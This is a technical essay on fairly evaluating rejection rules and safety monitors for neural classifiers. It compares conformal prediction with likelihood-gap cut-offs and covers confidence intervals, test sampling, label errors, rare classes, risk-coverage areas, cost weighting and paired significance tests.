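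A common shortcut is to calculate the interval from the normal curve instead. For 43 caught out of 44, this gives 93.3 to 102.1 per cent. The lower limit is too high, and the upper limit is impossible because it exceeds 100 per cent. If the rule had caught all 44, the interval would have zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the shortcut for samples smaller than a few hundred. It also notes that exact intervals are often wider than they need to be. For a safety claim, though, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

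If a rule's true catch rate is r, the chance that it catches all of n errors is r to the power n. This chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59 for r = 0.95, and at n = 299 for r = 0.99. A rule that misses nothing therefore needs 59 errors to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its catch rate is above 95 per cent, and 299 to show that it is above 99 per cent. If the lower end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval must exceed these rates, the rule needs 72 and 368 errors. A single miss raises the one-sided requirements to 93 and 473.

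The three networks made about one error per 680 states, so finding 299 errors would take about 204,000 test states. At the cruise controller's rate of about a second per state, a model checker could label those in a little over two days. Someone testing a tumour classifier has no model checker to label the inputs, and the more accurate the classifier, the more labelled inputs it takes to find each error.

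The whole test set is the denominator for a different quantity, the share of all inputs that are accepted errors. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this the generalized risk. With one accepted error in 30,000 states, the exact confidence interval for this risk reaches up to 1.9 per 10,000. That is reassuring about the system, but much of the low risk comes from the accuracy of the networks, which would have made only about 15 errors per 10,000 without rejection.

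### Counting the dangerous errors separately

A catch rate pooled over all errors can hide a failure to catch the dangerous ones. Suppose a classifier makes 90 false positives, which cause needless stops, and 10 false negatives, which let the machine continue towards an accident. A method that catches every false positive but no false negatives would still have a pooled catch rate of 90%.

| Invented example | Rule A | Rule B |
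|---|---|---|
| False positives rejected | 90 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| False negatives rejected | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All errors rejected | 96 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Dangerous errors missed | 4 | 0 |

Rule A has the higher pooled catch rate, but it misses four of the ten dangerous errors (the false negatives), while rule B misses none. With so few false negatives, the exact intervals for the share caught overlap, at 26 to 88 per cent for A and 69 to 100 per cent for B. A paired test on the same inputs can be more sensitive than comparing intervals, but it can't make up for a shortage of false negatives. For a claim about dangerous errors, the 59 or 299 errors therefore all have to be false negatives.

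Coverage has the same weakness as a pooled catch rate, because it gives every error equal weight. *Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control (CNCRC)* calls the usual conformal guarantee "cost-blind" for this reason.

The meaning of a published false-negative rate also depends on its denominator. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) divides the false negatives by all test inputs, not just the unsafe ones. A rate of 0.2 per cent calculated this way means that the network misses 0.4 per cent of unsafe states if half the inputs are unsafe, but 4 per cent if one in twenty is.

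They used a sequential test to certify that rate. The tester draws labelled states until the evidence clearly favours one of two rates, 0.3 per cent or 0.1 per cent, with at most a 1 per cent chance of a wrong conclusion if either is the true rate. For three of their four main networks, about 2,300 states were enough, which is the number the formula requires when there are no false negatives. A network with a true rate between the two, such as 0.25 per cent, could pass more than 1 per cent of the time. A tester could use the same procedure for a catch rate, drawing inputs until they include enough errors.

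The term "positive" can mislead because papers use it in opposite senses. Phan and colleagues call an unsafe state positive, but in the 2023 tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues, "positive" means that the machine meets its safety requirement. The dangerous errors in the tutorial are therefore false positives.

### Where the test inputs come from

Phan and colleagues describe several ways to draw states for a test. Uniform sampling gives every state in the allowed range the same chance of being picked, including combinations of speed and position that the machine may never reach. To imitate actual use, they simulate many runs from the machine's normal starting states and sample from the states those runs pass through.

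The choice of test data can greatly change the measured error rate. A network for a car's powertrain made 332 errors per 10,000 uniform samples, while a similar network made none on 10,000 in-use samples. For the cruise controller, the error rate rose from about 5 per 10,000 uniform samples to 86 per 10,000 in-use samples. The networks tested on in-use samples had also been trained on a mixture of uniform and in-use states, so the test inputs may not explain the whole change.

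The powertrain test can't show how well a rejection rule catches errors, because the classifier made none. A tester could look for errors among uniform samples instead, but the rule may catch a different share of errors there than among the states the car actually meets.

Balanced sampling takes equal numbers of safe and unsafe states. It suits machines that are rarely in danger, because it gives far more chances for a false negative. Phan and colleagues went further and searched for failures. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising states, to find states where the network's output differed most from the true label. In early rounds it found hundreds or thousands of false negatives. After five to ten rounds of retraining, it found none for three of four systems, but it still found about 70 per round for the powertrain.

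Searching for errors is the best way to find out whether a rule misses any, but it doesn't reliably measure how often the machine will make the missed errors in use. If a rule catches 60 per cent of the errors found by a search, the other 40 per cent are real and worth fixing, but the 60 per cent is not an estimate of the catch rate on the road. A search that finds no errors also doesn't prove that none are left.

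Calibration and test data are exchangeable if the tester draws both in the same way, whether uniformly, from use, or balanced, and then divides them at random. The coverage measured in the test will then match the guarantee. This match tests the software more than it tests safety, because the guarantee applies to the running machine only if the calibration data resemble the inputs it receives in use, so sampling from use is the natural default. Calibrating on one kind of sample and testing on another breaks exchangeability. A failure search also breaks it, because it picks test inputs that the network gets wrong.

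### Reweighting an oversampled class

A tester can still use a balanced sample to estimate how a rule performs in use by weighting each class by its share in use divided by its share in the sample. Suppose 5 per cent of the machine's states in use are unsafe, and a test of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe states finds that the rule rejects 200 of the safe states and 500 of the unsafe ones. Each unsafe state gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each safe state gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimated rejection rate in use is therefore (500 × 0.1 + 200 × 1.9)/10,000, or 4.3 per cent.

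| Invented example | Balanced sample | Reweighted to 5% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 200 | 20 |
| False negatives rejected | 160 | 16 |
| False positives | 40 | 76 |
| False positives rejected | 40 | 76 |
| States rejected | 700 | 430 |
| Accepted error rate | 0.43% | 0.04% |
| Share of all errors caught | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| Share of false negatives caught | 80% | 80% |

Reweighting cuts the accepted error rate to a tenth and raises the pooled catch rate by more than twelve points, although the rule is the same. The catch rate for false negatives doesn't change, because they are all unsafe states and so have the same weight, which cancels out.

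Oversampling unsafe states is worthwhile because it gives a more precise estimate of the share of false negatives caught. With 10,000 ordinary in-use states, the tester would expect only 20 false negatives, and catching 16 of them gives an interval from 56 to 94 per cent. With 200 false negatives from a balanced test, catching 160 narrows the interval to about 74 to 85 per cent. The figure for false positives becomes less precise, because the balanced test includes 5,000 safe states instead of 9,500.

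*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) points out that overall coverage is also an average of the class coverages, weighted by how common each class is. If the prediction sets contain the true label for 99 per cent of safe states and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, overall coverage is 89.5 per cent in the balanced sample and about 98 per cent in use. A pooled calibration set with too many unsafe states must be weighted to match how common each class is in use, though class-conditional calibration doesn't need this weighting.

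The weights are correct only if the tester picks states at random within each class. Phan and colleagues get their unsafe states by starting from an accident and simulating backwards. This is quick, but it probably produces some kinds of unsafe state more often than others, and a single weight for the whole class can't correct that.

### Near-copies, later dates and other sites

Two frames taken a second apart in the same video are almost identical. If one is in the calibration set and the other is in the test set, information leaks between the sets, and the test makes the rule look better than it is. Scans of one patient or variants of one malicious program cause the same problem when they are split between the sets.

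Suppose a network confidently misclassifies all 30 frames of one video, and a random split puts 15 in the calibration set and 15 in the test set. Suppose also that the rule rejects any prediction with a gap no larger than the largest gap among the calibration mistakes. The rule misses a test frame from that video only if its gap is larger than the gaps of all the video's 15 calibration frames, which has a probability of at most one in sixteen. The rule therefore catches, on average, at least about 94 per cent of these errors. If the whole video had been in the test set, the cut-off would have depended on other mistakes, and the rule might have missed all 30 frames.

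Measuring coverage won't reveal the problem. A random split makes the calibration and test frames exchangeable with each other, so coverage on the test frames matches the guaranteed level. But a video filmed after the system goes into service is not exchangeable with either set.

The remedy is to assign each video, patient or program family entirely to the calibration set or the test set. The training data must be kept separate in the same way, because a network trained on some of a patient's scans will be unusually confident about that patient's other scans, and the calibration scores will be too low.

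Near-copies also make the sample look larger than it is. Catching 300 of 300 errors gives an interval from 98.8 to 100 per cent. But if the errors come from only three videos, and the rule tends to catch either all or none of a video's errors, the result is closer to catching three of three, which gives an interval from 29 to 100 per cent.

When data are split by video, the calibration and test data still come from the same period and the same cameras. To estimate how a rule will perform under drift, a tester can calibrate on earlier data and test on later data, as the malware studies did, or calibrate at some hospitals and test at another. These splits break exchangeability on purpose, so a shortfall in coverage is a finding, not a mistake in the method. Jaeger and colleagues ran a test of this kind on tissue data, and accepted errors rose steeply at a new hospital.

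Scans from one new hospital are a sample of one hospital, however many there are. With ten hospitals, the tester can hold out each in turn and report all ten results. The worst result is probably more useful to an eleventh hospital than the average.

### When the label is wrong

A wrong label can turn a confident, correct prediction into an apparent missed error. Suppose a network gets 20 of 10,000 test inputs wrong and the rule catches 19 of them. Now suppose 10 other inputs, 0.1 per cent of the test set, have wrong labels, and the network confidently gives the right answer for each. The rule accepts those answers, as it should, but they count as missed errors. The measured catch rate falls from 19 of 20 (95 per cent) to 19 of 30 (63 per cent).

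Wrong labels in the calibration set cause a different problem, because they can raise the cut-off so far that the rule rejects nearly everything. With 6,000 calibration examples, the same rate of label errors gives about six examples with a nonconformity score close to 1. At ε = 0.0005, the cut-off is the third-highest score, which comes from one of these six. Choosing ε below the rate of label errors therefore makes little sense.

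A tester can start by checking a random sample of labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates a dataset's rate of label errors this way, by relabelling part of it and computing an exact interval. But finding no mistakes in 300 labels only shows that the rate is below about 1 per cent, which is five times the network's own error rate of 0.2 per cent in this example. Checking every apparent missed error is more efficient, since there are few of them. Checking only those would make the rule look safer than it is, because a wrong label can also agree with a wrong prediction and hide a real miss. The tester should therefore recheck some of the accepted "correct" predictions too.

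Labels from a model checker can also be biased if the tester counts undecided states as unsafe, because some of the false negatives may then be safe states that the network labelled correctly. Phan and colleagues planned to count undecided states this way, but their checker decided every state.

### Evidence on rare classes

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) measured how ordinary, pooled calibration affects a rare class. They used 15 two-class datasets, including card fraud, breast lesions and rock bursts in mines, in which the rarer class made up 0.17 to 30 per cent of the examples. They tested seven kinds of classifier, three ways of adjusting the likelihoods and ten random splits, with a coverage target of 90 per cent.

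Ordinary calibration covered 30.5 per cent of the rare class on average, and coverage near zero was not typical. Coverage was 57.7 per cent for credit defaults, 4.0 per cent for rock bursts, and 0.8 per cent for truck air-pressure system failures with gradient-boosted trees. Class-conditional calibration raised the average to 92.2 per cent and the truck figure to 89.8 per cent, but it also raised the average rejection rate from 12.5 to 38.3 per cent.

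The truck result follows almost directly from the target of 90 per cent coverage overall. Only 1.7 per cent of the trucks had failures, so the procedure can cover none of those and still reach the target by covering about 92 per cent of the healthy trucks.

But even with coverage of 0.8 per cent, the rule may reject some of the other 99.2 per cent of failures rather than pass them as healthy. A classifier that called every truck healthy would be wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so ε = 0.10 is almost certainly far above this classifier's error rate. At such a level, no set contains both labels, and doubtful trucks get empty sets, so Singh and colleagues send them to a technician. A failure whose set lacks the right label may therefore have been called healthy or sent to a technician, and coverage doesn't distinguish between the two. To measure safety, a study should report the share of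 failures whose set contains only "healthy".

The benchmark also compares costs, assigning 10 to a missed rare case, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review. Class-conditional calibration with rejection cost 0.313 per case, 39 per cent less than the 0.510 for a classifier with a cost-based threshold and no rejection. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same classifier's cost as 0.340, which would reduce the saving to 8 per cent. Review costs can't explain the difference, since this classifier sends no cases for review. The coverage results look more dependable than the savings. The comparison also includes a single cut-off on the top likelihood but not a separate cut-off for each class, which would be a fairer comparison.

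Some of the datasets are small. The one on oil spills has about 50 spills among 937 satellite images, so a calibration set with a fifth of the data would contain about ten spills. With a target of 90 per cent, the true coverage of spills would then fall between 69 and 99.7 per cent for 95 per cent of calibration sets. Singh and colleagues themselves recommend other methods, such as pooling similar classes, when the rare class has fewer than 50 calibration examples.

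The shortage is worse when there are many classes. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) notes that training uses up most examples of rare classes, leaving few or none for calibration. In Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, the median class has three held-out examples, according to *Predicted Class Correction*. With three examples, no p-value can be below 1/4, so class-conditional calibration at ε = 0.10 includes that class in every prediction set. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that cut-offs from so few examples are noisy and often make the sets too large.

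*Predicted Class Correction* estimates a cut-off for a class that has no calibration examples. It uses a description of the class to predict how far the class's own cut-off lies from the pooled one, based on the pattern in the other classes. On ImageNet, this raised coverage of the worst-covered class by 5.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 11.0. The method keeps the guarantee only for all classes together, so a user who needs a guarantee about one dangerous class still has to collect examples of that class.

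## How should the two methods be compared fairly?

A comparison between conformal rejection and the likelihood gap can mislead, even with enough labelled errors, if the two methods use different networks, labelled data or rejection rates.

The network determines which errors a rule has to catch. Suppose one network makes 10 errors that are hard to spot, and its rule catches 8. A second network makes the same 10 errors and 90 obvious ones, and its rule catches 98. The catch rates are 80 and 98 per cent, but both rules miss two errors. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method can look good this way by making the classifier worse. A tester can avoid this by training one network, freezing it, and applying every rule to the same outputs.

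### Six rules for one network

At least six rules are worth testing on the frozen network.

| Rule | Score | How the tester sets the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary gap | Likelihood gap | Picks a number without labelled data, such as 0.9 |
| Tuned gap | Likelihood gap | Finds the lowest value that meets the error target on the calibration set |
| Bounded gap | Likelihood gap | Finds the lowest value whose upper bound on the accepted error rate meets the target |
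| Pooled conformal | One minus the likelihood | Uses one calibration quantile for all classes |
| Class-wise conformal | One minus the likelihood | Uses a separate calibration quantile for each class |
| Feature conformal | Distance from the input's features to the class average | Uses one calibration quantile of these distances |

Each of the following pairs isolates one question, or nearly so.

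| Pair | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary gap and tuned gap | Access to calibration data |
| Tuned gap and bounded gap | The extra rejections that a guarantee costs |
| Tuned gap and pooled conformal | The way of placing the cut-off and, with more than two classes, the ranking |
| Bounded gap and pooled conformal | A guarantee on accepted errors instead of one on coverage |
| Pooled conformal and class-wise conformal | Class-wise cut-offs |
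| Pooled conformal and feature conformal | Extra information from the features |

Comparing the likelihood gap at an arbitrary cut-off with class-wise conformal rejection would change the calibration data, the number of cut-offs and the method all at once, so if conformal rejection did better, we couldn't tell which change was responsible.

Two more rules are useful as controls. One uses the gap with a separate tuned cut-off for each predicted class, and the other uses a plain tuned cut-off on the feature distance. Without these controls, conformal rejection could be credited with gains that come from class-wise cut-offs or features, which a simpler rule can use just as well.

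### The same labels for every rule

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested five scores on one frozen network in much this way, though without the likelihood gap or a conformal rule. The network classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Gogulapati used 45,000 of the 50,000 labelled training images to train the network and 2,000 to choose which version of it to keep. Another 1,000 were used to compute the class averages for a distance score, 1,000 to fit combined scores and list candidate cut-offs, and 1,000 for calibration. Gogulapati used the 10,000 test images only after the rules were finished.

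With 1,000 calibration images and a target of at most 5 per cent error, a rule based on entropy accepted 84.8 per cent of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05 per cent of those. A rule that combined entropy, top likelihood and feature distance accepted 80.6 per cent, of which the network misclassified 2.21 per cent. The entropy rule missed about 174 of the network's 708 errors, and the combined rule missed about 178 despite rejecting about 420 more images. Entropy was clearly better here, but the experiment covers only one training run on one dataset.

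The distance score also had an advantage because it used 1,000 labelled images that the top likelihood and entropy don't need. A tester can remove this advantage by giving the other rules 1,000 more calibration examples or by computing the class averages from the training images.

With only 250 calibration images, Gogulapati could not certify any cut-off for the 5 per cent target, using either the distance score or the three-part combination. After the bounds are corrected for 315 combinations of score, cut-off and calibration size, a cut-off needs at least 171 accepted calibration images even if none of them is misclassified, so one or two confident mistakes can rule out every cut-off. When no cut-off is certified, the rule accepts nothing, and Gogulapati reports its accepted error rate as undefined because recording it as zero would make the rule look perfect.

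The tester also has to fix ε before seeing the test labels. Trying 20 values of ε on the test set and reporting the best one, while using a single cut-off for the gap, would favour the conformal rule. The tester can instead choose ε on separate labelled tuning data and let the gap rules use the same data. The tester should also decide beforehand whether to reject an input when its conformal set contains only one label and that label differs from the network's prediction.

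### Measures at a single cut-off

Four measures describe a rule once its cut-off is fixed:

rejection rate = rejected inputs / all inputs

missed-error rate = missed errors / all errors

accepted error rate = missed errors / accepted inputs

generalized risk = missed errors / all inputs

When two rules reject the same number of inputs from the same network, the last three measures always rank them the same way, because only the number of missed errors can differ. The rankings can differ when the rejection rates do. Suppose a network makes 50 errors on 10,000 inputs. One rule accepts 9,900 inputs and misses 10 errors, and another accepts 5,000 and misses 6. The second has a lower missed-error rate (12 per cent against 20) but a higher accepted error rate (0.12 per cent against 0.10).

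### Equal rejection rates

A rule can appear safer simply because it rejects more. In this invented example, a two-class network again makes 50 errors on 10,000 inputs.

| | Gap with a low cut-off | Pooled conformal | Gap with a higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs rejected | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Errors rejected | 40 | 47 | 47 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 160 | 553 | 553 |
| Missed-error rate | 20% | 6% | 6% |
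| Accepted error rate | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

In the first two columns, the conformal rule misses 3 errors and the gap rule misses 10, but the conformal rule rejects 600 inputs, three times as many as the gap rule. The difference disappears once the tester raises the gap cut-off until the gap rule also rejects 600. With two classes and pooled calibration, it must disappear because both rules then reject the same inputs, apart from ties.

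*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a real experiment. The experiment tested two monitors for a small CIFAR-10 classifier on images that included versions with altered brightness. One monitor checked for unusual features inside the classifier. The other used features from an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The rates below follow from the published results.

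| | Auto-encoder features | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 48.8% | 22.8% |
| Share of errors caught | 57% | 23% |
| Accepted error rate | 27% | 33% |

The auto-encoder monitor caught more than twice as many errors as the monitor with classifier features, mostly because it rejected more than twice as many images. The monitor with classifier features rejected 22.8 per cent of the images and did no better than chance, since rejecting that many at random would catch about 22.8 per cent of the errors. The auto-encoder monitor rejected 48.8 per cent of the images and caught 57 per cent of the errors, compared with about 49 per cent for random rejection at the same rate.

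Some rejection rates are too low to be informative. If a network is wrong on 0.5 per cent of inputs, a rule that rejects 0.2 per cent must miss at least 60 per cent of the errors, however good its ranking is. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, express the same limit in terms of accuracy. If a classifier is right on a share p of inputs and the rule accepts a share c, at most p/c of the accepted predictions can be right. The researchers tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases, and the best model put the correct diagnosis first in 4.6 per cent of cases. Accepting a tenth of that model's diagnoses could therefore give at most 46 per cent accuracy, even with a perfect ranking.

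The comparison should also test each rule at the cut-off its calibration procedure chose, because users will run it there. A procedure that chooses a bad cut-off is a weakness of the rule. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from their mass spectra, reports both a measure of ranking and the share of predictions accepted at a cut-off chosen to bound the error rate. It also checks on held-out data that the error rate stays within the bound.

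### Rejection rates that a conformal rule cannot reach

A tester may not be able to set a conformal rule to a chosen rejection rate. The distance-based rule that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested always rejected at least about 60 per cent of inputs, because lowering ε adds a label to some empty sets but also adds a second label to some one-label sets.

The pooled likelihood score has a different problem. When there are two classes and ε is below the network's own error rate, the cut-off can lie only at the gap of a calibration mistake, unless the rule rejects everything. The machine's network from the earlier worked example made two mistakes on 19 calibration examples, with gaps of 0.40 and 0.80, so only those two cut-offs are available. If a cut-off of 0.40 rejects 1 per cent of new states and 0.80 rejects 5 per cent, the rule can't reject 3 per cent. Raising ε above the error rate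 makes many of the missing rejection rates available, because the cut-off then lies at the gap of a correctly classified example.

It is easier to set the conformal rule first and then move the gap cut-off until both methods reject the same number of test inputs. Matching the counts this way uses no test labels. If several inputs tie at the cut-off, the tester can reject some of them at random and average the result over many draws.

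### Areas under the curve

Researchers often want one number that summarizes a ranking at every possible cut-off. The usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, where "coverage" means the share of inputs accepted. To calculate it, sort the N test inputs from most to least confident. For each k from 1 to N, accept the first k and compute the accepted error rate. The area is the average of these N rates:

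AURC = (1/N) × sum over k of (errors among the first k / k)

Lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommended this as the main measure for comparing rejection methods, since it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, a group that includes Jaeger, argued against it. Their replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, divides by N every time instead of by k:

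AUGRC = (1/N) × sum over k of (errors among the first k / N)

They object that the older area, the AURC, gives a few confident errors far too much weight. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the accepted error rate is 100 per cent when one prediction is accepted, at least 50 per cent when two are, and at least 10 per cent when ten are. With 10,000 inputs, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error halfway down the ranking, but only twice as much to the AUGRC.

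Traub and colleagues illustrate this with three scores that each rank 20 predictions. The example below has the same pattern, but the positions of the errors are invented. Position 1 is the most confident prediction.

| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1, 19, 20 | 12, 13, 15 | 9, 12, 14, 17 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Chance that an error looks more doubtful than a correct prediction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
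| AURC | 18.8% | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| AUGRC | 5.75% | 5.75% | 8.0% |

A and B have the same accuracy and order the same share of pairs correctly, but A's AURC is more than twice as high because of one confident error. C has lower accuracy than A and orders a smaller share of pairs correctly, yet it has a better AURC. A and B have the same AUGRC, and C's is worse.

On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score had higher accuracy and a better ranking than an entropy score averaged over many passes through a network, but the entropy score had the better AURC. DeepGamblers made 446 errors, and four confident ones caused the first four peaks in its curve. The images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so the AURC may partly have measured mistakes in the dataset. In a larger benchmark, switching from the AURC to the AUGRC changed the three best of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

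The objection is convincing for a controller that accepts most of its inputs. The first error weighs so heavily in the AURC because the AURC also counts rules that accept only a handful of predictions, and nobody would use such a rule in a car. But confident errors are still the hardest to catch with any cut-off, so the tester should examine each one and check its label.

With a frozen network, the AUGRC adds less than it seems to. For a large test set,

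AUGRC = (1 − D) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

where a is the classifier's accuracy and D is the chance that an error looks more doubtful than a correct prediction. All the rules share the same a, so the AUGRC puts them in exactly the same order as D. Its advantage is that it measures something a user cares about, the average share of all inputs that become missed errors.

The tester can't calculate D or either area without labels. Jiang and colleagues prove that unlabelled scores alone can't show whether ranking by the gap between the two highest scores is better than ranking by the top score. Suppose the gap and the top score vary independently. In one situation, the prediction is right exactly when the gap is above its median. In another, it is right exactly when the top score is above its median. The scores look identical in both situations, but accepting the half with the larger gaps gives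 100 per cent accuracy in the first and 50 per cent in the second. (Two likelihoods that sum to one can't behave like this, because the top one determines the gap.)

### What a measure of ranking leaves out

AURC and AUGRC both ignore the cut-off that the rule uses. The likelihood gap ranks inputs the same way whether its cut-off is arbitrary or tuned, so both versions have the same AURC and AUGRC, even if one misses 45 of 50 errors and the other misses 3. A study that reports only these areas therefore can't show any benefit from calibration data or a guarantee, since both affect only the cut-off.

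An area also averages over many cut-offs that a user would never choose. If a controller has to accept at least 95 per cent of inputs, only a twentieth of the curve is relevant. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which measures errors on a chosen set of critical classes, describes how a rule can have the better area by doing better when accepting 50 to 70 per cent of inputs, yet miss more critical cases when accepting 80 per cent. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range. For a controller with one fixed cut-off, comparing missed errors at two or three realistic rejection rates is probably more useful.

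A conformal rule that accepts only one-label sets may not give a single ranking of inputs, because as ε rises it can reject an input, then accept it, then reject it again. To calculate an area under a curve, the tester must choose a number to sort by, such as confidence. The area then describes that number, not the conformal rule.

### Adding costs

Counting all missed errors equally can favour the more dangerous rule. A tester can instead give each kind of outcome a weight:

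cost = w₁ × missed dangerous errors + w₂ × other missed errors + w₃ × needless rejections

A needless rejection is the rejection of a correct prediction. In the invented example below, one rule uses a single cut-off for 10,000 states, and the other is stricter about "safe" answers and laxer about "unsafe" ones.

| | Single cut-off | Stricter about "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangerous errors | 4 | 1 |
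| Other missed errors | 3 | 8 |
| Needless rejections | 200 | 600 |
| Cost with weights of 100, 5 and 1 | 615 | 740 |
| Cost with weights of 1,000, 5 and 1 | 4,215 | 1,640 |

The single cut-off misses fewer errors in total and has a lower weighted loss when a dangerous error weighs 100, but the stricter rule has a far lower loss at a weight of 1,000. The two rules break even at a weight of about 142, because the stricter rule avoids three dangerous errors but adds five other errors and 400 needless rejections. Few users know exactly how much worse an accident is than a needless stop, but many could say whether it is more or less than 142 times as bad. The tester should therefore report the break-even weight along with the losses.

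Guerin and colleagues define three measures for a monitor. Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor. If every error is equally harmful, these are the numbers of rejected errors, missed errors and needless rejections, each divided by the number of inputs. But they point out that misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit is worse than misreading a 30 limit as a 20, and their definitions allow for such differences.

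Counting errors one input at a time can be misleading. In one driving-simulator study, a car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars, while the researchers disturbed the camera images in various ways. A monitor stopped the car when the images or detections looked wrong. It caught about three quarters of the detection errors and raised false alarms on 6.5 per cent of frames. Over whole drives, however, it prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut the car's driving time by 80 per cent because a single false alarm ended the drive.

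Rejection can itself be dangerous. In another of their tests, a drone had to find a place for an emergency landing. The monitor looked good when they counted only the unsafe sites it rejected. When they measured the safety of the site finally chosen, it removed only about a third of the hazard, partly because it sometimes rejected a good site when no other was available. A needless rejection is mostly an inconvenience for a car that can slow down and wait for a model checker, but for the drone it should be given a weight much closer to that of a missed error.

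Availability is still a problem in practice. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several kinds of monitor for camera-based aircraft landing and concluded that the monitors made the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### Paired tests on the same errors

If two rules run on the same network and reject the same number of inputs, the tester can compare them error by error with the exact version of McNemar's test. The test counts only the errors that one rule catches and the other misses, since the rest don't help to tell the rules apart. If the rules were equally good, each counted error would be as likely to favour one rule as the other.

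Suppose the conformal rule catches three errors that the gap rule misses, and the gap rule catches none that the conformal rule misses. If either rule were equally likely to be the one that catches each of these errors, the chance of the same rule catching all three would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, so this result is weak evidence of a difference. With six such errors, the chance falls to 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. With five, it is about 0.06. If the gap rule catches one error that the conformal rule misses, the conformal rule must catch at least eight that the gap rule misses to meet the same limit.

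In the 2019 experiment on unsafe machine states, the conformal rules caught 43 of 44 errors. Another rule could have caught at most one more, so the test set was too small to show that any rule was better than conformal rejection. It could have shown that a rule was worse, but only if that rule missed at least six of the errors that conformal rejection caught.

The coin-toss argument assumes that the errors are independent, so six extra errors from the same video should count as roughly one. A claim about danger needs a separate test on only the dangerous errors.

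Comparing many rules requires stronger evidence, just as trying many cut-offs does, and six rules form 15 pairs. Traub and colleagues use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then reduces the divisor by one for each larger p-value and stops at the first failure. With 15 pairs, the strongest result needs a p-value of about 0.003, which means catching ten extra errors and losing none. If the tester names only three pairs beforehand, seven extra errors are enough.

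With two classes, the tuned gap and pooled conformal rejection should give the same results at the same rejection rate, except for ties. Comparing them is therefore mainly a test of the software, and any other difference points to a programming mistake.

### Repeating the calibration

A single calibration set can make a rule look unusually good or bad by chance, so the tester should draw many calibration sets from a larger labelled pool, recompute every cut-off for each one, and run the rules on the same test set each time. The tester should report the median result and the range that contains, say, 90 per cent of the results. A rule that catches 95 per cent of errors in a typical draw but 60 per cent in one draw out of 20 may be a worse choice than one that always catches 90 per cent.

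The network has to stay frozen throughout. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues repeated one of their experiments 1,000 times, but they also reshuffled the training data, so the spread in their results mixes the effects of training and calibration. To measure how much training matters as well, a tester can repeat the whole procedure with several networks and report the results for each.

The tester should compute each measure separately for each draw, then average the results. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) split its data into five parts and adjusted the likelihoods separately for each. Pooling the predictions from all five parts mixes likelihoods on different scales, so the pooled area can differ appreciably from the average of the five areas. The study bases its conclusions on the separate areas. *Calibrated selective prediction using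 deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) likewise calculates the AURC and the AUGRC separately for each set of 1,000 images.

The difference between two rules should also be calculated within each draw, because reporting a separate range for each rule can hide a consistent difference. An unlucky calibration set hurts both rules, so both may catch from 70 to 95 per cent of errors across draws, even though one catches two more errors than the other in nearly every draw.

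Testing a thousand calibration sets on the same 44 errors still provides evidence from only 44 errors. Traub and colleagues' significance test has this weakness because they applied it to 500 resamples of their test data. The tester decides how many resamples to draw, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes significant. It is safer to report the range of the differences across resamples and check whether it includes zero.
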